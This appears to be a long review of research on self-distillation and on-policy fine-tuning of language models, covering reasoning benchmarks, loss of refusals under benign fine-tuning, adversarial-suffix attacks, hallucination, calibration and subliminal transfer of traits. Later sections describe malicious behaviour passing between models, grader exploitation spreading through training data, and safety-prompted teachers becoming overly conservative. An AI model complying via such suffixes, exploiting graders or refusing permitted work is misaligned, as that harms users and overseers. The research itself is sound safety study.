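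These failures bear on the assumption behind SDFT-2026. If a prompted teacher really matched the best policy, its updates would point the same way as reinforcement learning's. With rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy multiplies the probability of every right response by some number b and every wrong one by a smaller number a. Since π(y) × ∇ log π(y) sums to zero over all responses, the direction of an SFT update on the teacher's samples is

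Σ π\*(y) × ∇ log π(y) = (b − a) × Σ over right responses of π(y) × ∇ log π(y)

The sum on the right is the policy gradient. Adhinarta and colleagues prove the same for on-policy distillation, then measure how well each method's first update lines up with the policy gradient on unseen problems. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For maths on Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored +0.12 and every version of OPSD scored about −0.16. But the test covers only a tiny first step, and some OPSD runs with negative scores went on to make large gains. Results on Olmo 3 were too noisy to interpret, and Adhinarta and colleagues did not test SDFT-2026 itself.

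### Self-Rewarding PPO

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, also train on-policy from demonstrations alone, but they get the reward from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. They run ordinary SFT on a pre-trained model, then continue with PPO on the reward

r(y) = log π(y|x) after SFT − log π(y|x) before SFT

This has the same form as the implicit reward in SDFT-2026. It doesn't require a demonstration for the current prompt, so the PPO stage can use prompts that nobody has answered.

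On Mistral 7B, SFT averaged 30.0 across tests of instruction following, maths, science and chat. PPO raised the average to 32.4, while SPIN reached 28.3. About three fifths of PPO's improvement over SFT came from AlpacaEval, where the win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.2%, or from 9.0% to 12.5% after correcting for length. Maths scores barely changed.

The reward pushes the model further in the direction SFT took it. Suppose SFT raised the probability of one phrasing from 0.1 to 0.3 and left another at 0.3. The SFT model uses both equally often, but the first gets a reward of 1.10 and the second gets 0, so PPO shifts the model towards the first. PPO would exaggerate a bad habit from the demonstrations in the same way. The method also can't prevent forgetting during SFT, because it starts afterwards, whereas SDFT-2026 skips the SFT stage.

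### Why did thinking models get worse?

SDFT-2026, OPSD and SDPO mostly trained on short answers from models that were not thinking. In July 2026, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tried self-distillation on long reasoning traces. They trained five thinking models on maths problems, with the full solution in the teacher's prompt, and tested them on the three competition benchmarks with up to 38,912 tokens per answer:

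| Model | Before | After self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 61.2 | 60.4 |

All five got worse, and did so again in two repeat runs with different random seeds. Olmo's drop is small enough to be chance. When Kaur and colleagues limited answers to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before training, or better. They fell behind only when allowed to think for longer, and their average response shrank from about 19,400 tokens to 15,400.

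The 4,096-token limit on training responses is unlikely to explain this, because two runs on the smallest model had the same limit and opposite results. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and no solutions in its prompt, the 1.7B student's average rose from 37.2 to 39.2. When the same teacher also had the solutions, the student's average fell to 35.0. The drop caused by adding the solutions is much larger than chance would explain, while the two-point gain without them is borderline.

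Kaur and colleagues attribute the harm to suppressed self-correction. A thinking model often reaches points where several continuations are plausible, and it marks some of them with words such as "wait" or "maybe". A teacher with the solution in its prompt rarely needs these words. Suppose a student's first attempt is right 60% of the time, and checking its work fixes half of its errors, which raises its accuracy to 80%. A teacher that can read the answer is right every time without checking. If the student learns from the teacher not to check, its accuracy drops back to 60%, because it can't see the answer.

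The token probabilities show this pattern. When the student wrote "But wait" in a response that ended in a wrong answer, the teacher with the solution gave the two words rewards of −1.96 and −4.97. It gave a "but" −12.70 in another response that ended correctly. Adding the solution also lowered the share of positions that counted as forks from about 8.3% to 3.5% in a thinking model, but hardly changed it in an instruction-trained one. After training, the 1.7B student wrote "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens if its larger teacher had the solutions. If the teacher didn't have them, the rate was 3.8, almost the same as before training.

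Kaur and colleagues say they have not shown that suppressed forks are the cause. Across the five models, backtracking words per thousand tokens fell by only about 2%, though verification words fell by 17%. Another possible explanation is style. A reference solution is a polished text with no false starts, and a model that has just read one may give similar text a higher probability. This would explain why the teacher discouraged "But wait" even in a response that was going wrong, where access to the solution should have led it to favor those words. Adhinarta and colleagues' experiment with swapped solutions also supports this explanation. The solution to an unrelated problem reduced the thinking teacher's benefit as much as the right one did, at least when they tested the student with thinking off. Testing solutions that include wrong turns and corrections would help to separate the two explanations.

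Self-distillation has improved a thinking model elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B Think on clinical questions whose demonstrations contained no reasoning. Accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7% with SDFT-2026 but fell to 23.5% with SFT. SFT taught the model to answer more briefly, shortening the average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273, compared with 4,180 under SDFT-2026.

The two results are compatible. Kaur and colleagues also found that Olmo was the least affected model, and it improved slightly when they trained it on Countdown puzzles instead of maths problems. Its clinical answers were less than a quarter as long as the maths responses that got worse, which suggests that they depended less on long search. Demonstrations without reasoning also give the teacher less to imitate. And Shenfeld and colleagues tested this model only on medicine, so it could have become worse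 at competition maths without them noticing.

### Proposed fixes

Kaur and colleagues don't solve the problem, but two of their experiments reduced the harm. Giving the teacher only the final answer kept long responses closer to their original length and accuracy, but produced smaller gains on short ones. When thinking was switched off during training, Qwen3-4B's score with thinking on barely changed, going from 59.1 to 59.0. Some developers already keep the extra context small. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, inserts a short hint into the teacher's prompt when it trains its Composer 2.5 model.

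Another approach removes the teacher's signal where it does harm. According to Kaur and colleagues, recent versions of OPSD ignore the divergence on words that express deliberation, a step they describe as necessary for stable training. This may not be enough for long reasoning. When they applied an unprivileged teacher's loss only to such words, the student improved about as much as when they applied it to the same number of random tokens. Decisions that change a solution's course evidently occur at ordinary words too, and a list of deliberation words would miss them.

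A hybrid method, Self-Distilled RLVR, keeps a reward for correct answers and uses the teacher only to adjust the size of each token's update. If the reward alone sets the direction, a "wait" in a correct response can still become more probable even when the teacher assigns it a low probability. However, the developer again needs a checker, which SDFT-2026 was meant to avoid. *A Brief Overview* (2026), on self-distillation in language models, lists other proposals, including *PAINT*, which works with partial solutions, and *Rebellious Student*, which reverses the teacher's signal to encourage exploration. Adhinarta and colleagues did not test the newer variants and still regard using privileged information to improve reasoning as an open problem.

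## Can training data be too close to what the model already does?

No text fits a model better than its own samples, but a model learns nothing systematic from them unless something filters or alters them. Averaged over everything the model might write, the SFT gradient is

Σ π(y) × ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y)

= ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The first line holds because ∇ log π(y) equals ∇π(y) divided by π(y), and the second because probabilities add up to 1. Training on a finite sample still moves the weights, but in no consistent direction, and it can harm the model, as it did in Thinking Machines' experiment with Qwen3-32B.

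Any systematic gain therefore has to come from a filter, from sampling in a way that changes the distribution, or from information the model lacks when it answers alone. (Added information can also backfire, as when a teacher that has read the solution discourages a student from checking its work.)

### Learning from a trained copy

Zhang, Dai and Peng, who introduced GRAPE, tested how far the preference for close-fitting data could go. They fine-tuned a base model, had it write new solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on those. The table compares this with training on the original demonstrations. The UltraInteract rows give averages over coding and maths tests, and the others give accuracy on MATH. Llemma is a model specialised in maths, and MetaMathQA is a dataset of solutions written with GPT-3.5:

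| Starting model | Source of demonstrations | Trained on demonstrations | Trained on the copy's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | UltraInteract | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraInteract | 36.8 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | UltraInteract | 20.3 | 15.1 |
| Mistral | Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| Llemma | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 23.6 |
| Mistral | MetaMathQA | 22.3 | 20.6 |
| Llemma | MetaMathQA | 28.1 | 21.4 |

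The copy's solutions did worse every time. Zhang, Dai and Peng attribute this to a loss of diversity in the solutions, but they did not measure diversity. They also mention no check on the copy's answers, and a model that scores 18% on MATH makes many mistakes, so errors could also explain the result. The test is also weak evidence about strictly self-generated text, because fine-tuning had already made the copy different from the starting model.

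A model can learn a lot from a copy of itself that training has improved. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, sampled 256 answers to each MATH training question from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, then ran SFT on up to eight correct answers per question. Accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.7% on the training questions, but only from 62.6% to 63.4% on the test questions. When they instead trained the same base model on correct answers from a copy trained with reinforcement learning, test accuracy reached 74.2%, close to the RL copy's 74.8%.

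Both datasets contained only correct answers and came from the same family of weights. The base model's own answers fit it more closely, but training on them taught it almost nothing that carried over to new questions. Kim and colleagues conclude that RL produces good responses that were absent from the model's original output. "Absent" may be too strong, since RL can only reinforce what the model samples along the way, but many small steps can evidently reach responses that one round of filtering doesn't.

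### Simple self-distillation

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, did without a filter and still got large gains. They took about 10,000 competitive programming problems, sampled one solution to each, and discarded only empty responses and one-line stubs. Ordinary SFT on the rest improved all six models they tried. The table gives scores on LiveCodeBench v6 before and after training. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@5 the chance that at least one of five does:

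| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2 | 23.0 → 24.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 → 57.8 | 67.5 → 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2 | 76.7 → 80.2 |

This doesn't contradict the zero-gradient argument, which Zhang, Bai and colleagues give themselves. They changed the distribution by sampling at a different temperature and, for every model but GPT-OSS, by truncation, which removes improbable tokens before each draw. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they used a temperature of 1.6, kept at most the 20 likeliest tokens, and of those kept the smallest set whose probabilities reached 0.8. Two invented positions show the effect of these settings:

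| Position | Model's probabilities | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| One clear choice | 0.97, then three tokens at 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Two real options | 0.70, 0.27, then three tokens at 0.01 | 0.64, 0.36 |

Training removes the unlikely tokens at both kinds of position. Where the model has a real choice, training also makes the remaining options more equally likely. Zhang, Bai and colleagues argue that this suits programming, where most positions allow only one sensible token and a few decide which algorithm the program will use. After training, a developer can sample at a higher temperature to explore different algorithms without bringing back as many stray errors.

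They also checked whether better sampling settings would have been enough without training. The original 30B model scored between 41.3% and 43.5% at every temperature they tried, far below 55.3%. This control is incomplete because each run in the sweep applied only one set of sampling settings. A student that learned its target perfectly would behave like the original model with two sets applied at each token, first the training settings and then the test settings.

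In a stress test, the training responses were sampled at temperature 2.0 without truncation. About 62% contained no usable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish. Training on them still raised pass@1 to 48.1%, so the model can't have gained mainly by copying correct programs. Learning the target exactly doesn't explain the gain either. Without truncation in training, a model that did so would, when sampled at temperature T, match the original model at 2T, and changing the temperature alone never raised the original model's pass@1 above 43.5%. Either the temperature sweep missed the relevant temperatures or training does something that the theory leaves out.

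Truncation did help. In a set of shorter runs, the best truncated setting reached 49.7%, more than any run without it.

Training on self-written text didn't fully protect other skills. The 30B models stayed within about two points of their old scores on maths, general knowledge and other programming tests. But Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell commands, and Llama fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on AIME 2024, often because it answered maths questions with a block of code.

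### What only outside text can supply

Altered sampling can change how often a model uses information it has learned, but it can't add information the model never learned, such as a medical formula or news of a flood that happened after its training data ended. Strategies and formats are less clear-cut, because a model may produce them very rarely instead of never. Even then, a filter almost always has nothing to keep.

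Researchers often look for such limits with pass@k at a large k. According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning solve only problems that the base model can already solve given enough attempts. By contrast, a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model distilled from DeepSeek R1 scored well above its base model at every k.

To find out what the distilled model had gained, Kim and colleagues trained their own model on a teacher's responses, using only questions the base model could already solve at least occasionally. Its accuracy rose, but the share of questions it could solve at all did not. DeepSeek's own distilled model, reportedly trained on 800,000 responses, improved on both measures. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to new knowledge rather than new styles of reasoning, but the two models were also trained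 on very different amounts of data.

*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) attributes more of the benefit of distillation to reasoning habits. In its experiments, fine-tuning on a small number of distilled examples worked better than reinforcement learning from the same base model, and the distilled model more often tried several approaches and commented on its own progress.

The limit on RL isn't absolute, either. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites work in which longer, carefully controlled RL runs extended what a model could solve. A model that learns easier problems first may begin to sample solutions to harder ones, as GPT-J did with longer sums in STaR.

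### Mixing expert traces into reinforcement learning

Several methods add outside solutions to an RL run so that the model can still learn when its own attempts fail. LUFFY, which Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, puts one DeepSeek R1 solution into each group of eight responses, with seven from the model. It weights each response by its reward minus the group's mean reward, which is GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation. The R1 solution therefore gets more weight when more of the model's attempts fail. If all seven fail, the mean reward is 1/8, so the R1 solution gets a weight of +0.875 and each attempt gets −0.125. If all seven succeed, every weight is zero.

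CHORD, from Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, adds the two losses together:

loss = (1 − μ) × GRPO loss + μ × SFT loss

One version, CHORD-μ, lowers μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, so training moves gradually from imitation to the model's own attempts. The other, CHORD-φ, holds μ at 0.1 and multiplies each expert token's loss by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model currently assigns to that token.

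Both groups had first tried weighting expert tokens by p, as DFT does, and both saw the model's entropy collapse. This supports the suspicion that DFT gains partly by sharpening a model's predictions. Their remedies differ. LUFFY replaces p with p/(p + 0.1), which strengthens the signal from unlikely tokens, while CHORD-φ plays down both very likely and very unlikely ones. The table shows the resulting push on an expert token's raw score. It leaves out factors common to the whole response and assumes that CHORD treats its weight as a constant:

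| Token's probability | SFT | Weighting by p | LUFFY | CHORD-φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.010 |

LUFFY weights a token with probability 0.01 about eight times as heavily as CHORD-φ does. The different starting models may explain this. Yan and colleagues worked mainly with a base model that had a lot to learn from R1, while Zhang, Xie and colleagues used instruction-trained models whose existing behavior they wanted to keep.

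For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, early SFT on R1's solutions disrupted those habits. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell for the first few epochs, climbed above its starting point, then slipped again as the model overfitted. A developer who stopped after one epoch would have concluded that the data was harmful. CHORD-φ scored 62.5% on AMC, a maths competition, compared with 52.1% for pure RL and 58.4% for the best SFT checkpoint followed by RL. Its answers averaged 2,444 tokens, between the original model's 659 and R1's 6,132, so it seems to have adopted only part of R1's style. When Zhang, Xie and colleagues switched to a weaker expert whose style was closer to the student's, the methods that relied most on imitation could gain more.

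LUFFY's published advantage has not survived a rerun. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in widely used training software. The more serious one discarded most of the gradient whenever the software split a batch into smaller pieces and kept the optimiser in the computer's main memory. It affected the SFT baselines but not LUFFY itself. Each cell gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average in maths, then in three tests of science and general knowledge:

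| Method | Yan and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.1 / 47.5 | 52.2 / 52.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 48.2 / 44.8 | 57.0 / 59.9 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 / 57.8 | 46.3 / 58.0 |

With the bugs fixed, plain SFT on R1's solutions beat LUFFY in maths, and SFT followed by RL beat every mixed method in the comparison. In maths, 50 steps of RL were enough to produce that lead.

The difference was larger on Llama 3.1 8B, which was pre-trained on less maths. Yan and colleagues had reported that pure RL failed on hard problems with this model because the model never earned a reward, while LUFFY made steady progress. In the rerun, SFT followed by RL averaged 43.7, compared with the 21.5 reported for the best mixed method. After SFT, the model could already solve about 60% of the training problems when RL began. It could also follow the full reasoning prompt, which earlier researchers had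 simplified because they thought Llama couldn't handle it.

The corrected results don't settle what works best in CHORD's setting, which had 5,000 maths demonstrations instead of 46,000 and an instruction-trained model to preserve. But for a base model with plenty of good demonstrations, Limozin and colleagues make a strong case for training on distant text at full strength first, then on the model's own text.

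### Does training on its own text narrow a model?

Average accuracy can rise while a model loses the ability to solve some problems. Suppose it solves one question 50% of the time and another 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average accuracy rises from 27.5% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 98% to 50%.

Earlier work found that repeated self-training reduces variety. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) trained models on generated text over 50 generations and found that diversity fell faster with a larger share of generated text. Fresh real data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that three methods of iterative self-improvement all made maths solutions more alike, whether they were right or wrong.

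Reinforcement learning may narrow a model more than SFT on its own filtered answers. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compared the two on GSM8K and measured the share of three-word sequences that were unique among a problem's correct solutions. The share was 0.44 after GRPO and 0.51 after filtered SFT. The two methods were indistinguishable on pass@32, so a model can lose variety in its reasoning without a visible loss of coverage. The evidence is limited to two runs per method and one easy benchmark.

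Kim and colleagues looked directly for lost coverage and found that, after RL, 17% of the test questions their base model had solved in one to four of 256 attempts went unsolved. They argue that easier questions dominate the updates at the expense of the hardest. However, the percentages are consistent with a group of only 18 questions, and chance could account for the losses. An unchanged model with a success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

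Simple self-distillation had the opposite effect, raising pass@5 more than pass@1 for all four Qwen models. Self-written data evidently doesn't have to narrow the range of a model's answers if the sampling preserves several good options. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) has a similar aim and makes the self-generated data cover more solution strategies before RL begins.

### When is distant data worth the disruption?

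Zhao, Wang and colleagues distinguish between making a model capable of new behavior and improving behavior it can already produce. A developer can get a rough idea of which is needed by sampling from the model. If a few dozen attempts at a prompt usually include a good answer, data closer to the model's own responses is the better choice, particularly for an instruction-trained model with habits worth keeping. The model then needs to become more reliable, and filtering out its bad answers can provide the training data. Training on one batch of its own answers may still teach it little, as Kim and colleagues found, so it helps to draw new samples as the model improves or to use answers from a copy that has already improved.

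If dozens of the model's own attempts produce nothing useful, or the task depends on facts the model has never seen, the training data has to come from another source, and some of its most important tokens will be improbable under the model. Selecting the most likely response or giving less weight to improbable tokens can then remove what the data was meant to teach. A base model has more to gain from such data and less assistant behavior to lose. When the model is already instruction-trained and there are only a few thousand demonstrations, there is more reason to limit their influence, as CHORD does, or to use outside solutions only for prompts the model can't solve.

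## Does fitting the data to the model preserve its safety training?

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests late in their training, and further fine-tuning can undo this even when the new data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat for one epoch on ordinary instruction data. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After training on Alpaca, the share of responses scoring 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. If refusal is an ability that models can forget like any other, training on data that fits the model should help preserve it.

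### Which harmless data weakens refusals?

Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might weaken safety because the model forgets its safety training, or because training it to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better.

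*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. Among the LoRA runs on the seven main models, this happened in all 21 that used Alpaca and 18 of the 21 that used Dolly, both general instruction datasets. Training all the weights on instruction data raised compliance further, to between 41 and 84%.

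Fine-tuning on GSM8K or a set of medical exam questions had little effect on refusals in most cases, though GSM8K raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. GSM8K's solutions, like Alpaca's answers, weren't written by the model being trained, so poor fit alone can't explain why some datasets weaken refusals and others don't. A dataset in which the assistant follows every kind of instruction may teach compliance in a way that school maths doesn't.

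To test whether the models still recognised harmful requests, Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activations and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version. At the last token before the answer begins, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weaker refusals. The separation at that point was smaller in versions whose compliance had risen more (a rank correlation of −0.87). Recognition evidently survives fine-tuning, but the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it weakens. However, the classifier shows only that the information is present, and the model may not be using it.

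### SDFT-2024's safety results

SDFT-2024, which rewrites demonstrations in the model's own words, provides the most direct test of whether better fit protects refusals. Yang, Pang and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat harmful requests from a test called AdvBench, first plain and then with an adversarial suffix, a string of text designed to make a model comply. The table gives the percentage of safe responses after training on original or rewritten answers. LIMA is a small curated dataset, and OpenHermes consists mostly of GPT-4's answers, with refusals filtered out:

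| Trained on | Plain, original | Plain, rewritten | Suffix, original | Suffix, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting model) | 99.8 | | 88.9 | |
| GSM8K | 82.1 | 87.1 | 54.8 | 65.6 |
| OpenFunctions | 98.3 | 99.2 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| MagiCoder | 96.7 | 97.9 | 83.7 | 88.7 |
| Alpaca | 86.5 | 96.2 | 52.7 | 86.2 |
| Dolly | 81.7 | 96.4 | 26.5 | 72.7 |
| LIMA | 81.4 | 94.4 | 58.1 | 78.1 |
| OpenHermes | 91.5 | 96.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 |

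Rewriting helped every time, but on GSM8K it prevented less than a third of the loss. The percentages fit a test of 520 requests, so the number of unsafe responses to plain requests rose from 1 to 93 with the original answers and to 67 with the rewritten ones. On the four instruction datasets, rewriting prevented between about half and 95% of the loss. (The Dolly row combines results from two versions of the rewriting prompt, which differ by about three points at most on suffixed requests.)

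The larger recovery on instruction data may come partly from added safety examples as well as from better fit. If Llama 2 Chat refused some instructions or added warnings while rewriting, the new dataset would contain safety examples that the original lacked. Counting the refusals and warnings in the rewritten data, then training again without them, would show how much they contributed.

The scoring was also crude, because a program judged whether each response was safe by matching keywords. A model trained on terse maths solutions might refuse a request without using any of the expected phrases and be counted as unsafe. A model that gave its usual apology but then complied could be counted as safe. Since rewriting is meant to preserve a model's usual wording, some of the apparent protection could be preserved phrasing rather than safer behaviour. The suffixes were also fixed in advance,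 so the results don't show how the models would hold up against an attacker who adapts.

Rewriting the answers also preserved more safety beyond the main setup. When Yang, Pang and colleagues trained all of Llama 2's weights on GSM8K, the safe rate on requests with suffixes fell to 37.3% with the original answers and 63.5% with rewritten ones. For Llama 3 8B trained on OpenFunctions, that rate fell from 94.8% to 79.8% with the original answers but rose to 96.2% with rewritten ones. On plain requests, the Llama 3 model's safe rate fell from 95.6% to 88.9% with the original answers and to 92.1% with rewritten ones.

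### Refusals and on-policy training

*Retaining by Doing* compares SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) on two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but reports their scores only as part of an average over five tasks outside the training data. That average fell much less after RL than after SFT. However, a ten-point fall on one safety test would lower the average by only two points, and a gain on another task could offset it. The near-zero average losses after RL are therefore encouraging, but they don't establish that RL preserved the models' refusals of harmful requests.

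Other work uses on-policy training to teach safety in the first place. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) distils safe behavior from a teacher that learned it during pre-training, then fine-tunes the students on GSM8K and measures how much more often attacks succeed. The increase was smaller for students that had learned safety on their own text than for those that had learned it on the teacher's text. Students trained on the teacher's text could even be less robust than a model with ordinary safety training. The GSM8K stage was ordinary fine-tuning, so the benefit came from how the students had learned safety. Fitting the GSM8K answers to the model as well might have added to that benefit.

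Safety training can also damage reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) train a model on its own responses, using targets from a frozen copy with safety guidance in its prompt. With the same data, this gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning than training on fixed text written by the model itself or by an outside teacher. The largest gain was 8.85 points, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The updates were concentrated on the early tokens, which determine whether the response complies or refuses. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety in nearly the same part of the response.

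The same approach can make a model too cautious. In pilot experiments for *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (2026), putting written safety principles in the prompt shifted the teacher towards short, overly conservative answers, and reverse KL amplified the shift in the student. A test that counts only refusals would score this as an improvement. The proposed remedy, which first calibrates the teacher with a round of SFT, improved both safety and helpfulness.

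### Unfamiliar facts and hallucination

Honesty is a different problem, because some demonstrations contain facts the model could not have produced itself. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the share of such examples in a question-answering dataset. The models learned the new facts slowly, and the more they learned, the more often they gave wrong answers to questions they could answer before fine-tuning.

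Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 it had never answered correctly. Accuracy on a separate set of known facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new answers. When they removed the unfamiliar questions, accuracy stayed high.

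Their remedy cut the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well. They call it self-distillation, although the model writes none of the training text. They first train the model for one epoch on familiar facts and freeze a copy. They then continue training on all the demonstrations, with a KL penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions. The text was the same with and without the penalty, so the improvement came from the penalty rather than from better-fitting data. When they trained a model on Alpaca, the method also reduced the drop in factual accuracy from its peak, from 7.4 points to 1.7.

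Another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues suggests that poor fit isn't the main cause of these errors. They taught a model invented facts about places identified by either city-like names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes. The model had no basis for predicting the answers in either case, but the city-like names made it forget facts about real cities, while the codes caused almost no forgetting even with a million new facts. The damage seems to come from overlap between the new names and the model's representations of existing ones. Rewriting a demonstration in the model's own words wouldn't remove that overlap.

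Methods that use the model's own answer whenever it is right, such as S3FT, also leave unfamiliar facts in the data, because those are the questions the model gets wrong. According to work summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions in the same style as the training answers to questions it didn't know. If those training answers are all confident, the model learns to guess confidently. Mixing in familiar facts doesn't fully solve the problem. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning on new individuals quickly degraded what the model knew about old ones, and replaying old data only partly prevented this.

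### Does the model know when it is wrong?

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on the same data with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.034 after SFT and 0.135 after GRPO, the on-policy method. GRPO still improved calibration slightly over the starting model, whose own training had ended with reinforcement learning. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that SFT repairs poor calibration than that RL causes it.

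The losses explain much of the difference. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs in the data, while a reward for correctness is highest when the model always gives its best answer. Training on self-written text doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy for calibration. The same model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1% after SFT on the original GSM8K solutions, but rose from 92.5% to 94.6% after SFT on labels distilled from the model itself.

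On-policy distillation can cause overconfidence in its own way. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) traces this to the teacher having information that the student lacks, such as the answer, so the student learns to sound as certain as the teacher without having that information.

### Can a model's own data pass on its faults?

Fitting data to a model preserves its bad behavior as well as its good behavior. For example, before Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Ministral 8B, it complied with 24.3% of the harmful requests they tested it on, and training that stays close to that model would preserve the weakness. More worryingly, text may carry a fault that no reader could find in it.

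Cloud and colleagues reported such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup. A teacher model prompted to love cats continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers. A student with the same starting weights but no such prompt is then trained with SFT on about 10,000 of these lists. Afterwards, the student names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. In Cloud and colleagues' view, when the two models share starting weights, imitating any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher in other respects too.

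The effect can extend to harmful behavior. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured a 29.55% transfer of malicious responses through SFT. They reduced it to 6.45% by limiting how far the student's activations could move in the direction associated with the trait.

The experiments don't support the broad concern in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) that any data from a teacher with a trait will carry the trait. Nief and colleagues found that transfer usually required similar prompts in training and testing. In their best run with Qwen's default prompt, the student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with that prompt and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer, and they saw no transfer at all in Llama 3.1.

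They also found no transfer when they trained all the weights, but that result depended on the settings. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (Feng, 2026) found transfer with full fine-tuning after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also found transfer with full fine-tuning, on a small model.

In subliminal learning experiments, the teacher differs from the student because researchers gave it a trait, through a prompt or through training. A model that trains on its own ordinary, unfiltered samples has no such difference to learn from, so these experiments don't imply that it will pick up new faults.

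The concern applies better to methods in which the model writing the data differs slightly from the student. SDFT-2024, like the cat experiment, uses one set of weights and adds text to the prompt only while the model is writing. An ordinary demonstration influences the model much less than an instruction to love cats, but it could still shift the model in ways that a check on the final answer would miss. Training on answers from an RL-trained copy, which worked well for Hou and colleagues and for Kim and colleagues, seems riskier. If the copy had learned to exploit its grader, its answers might pass on that tendency even after being filtered for correctness.

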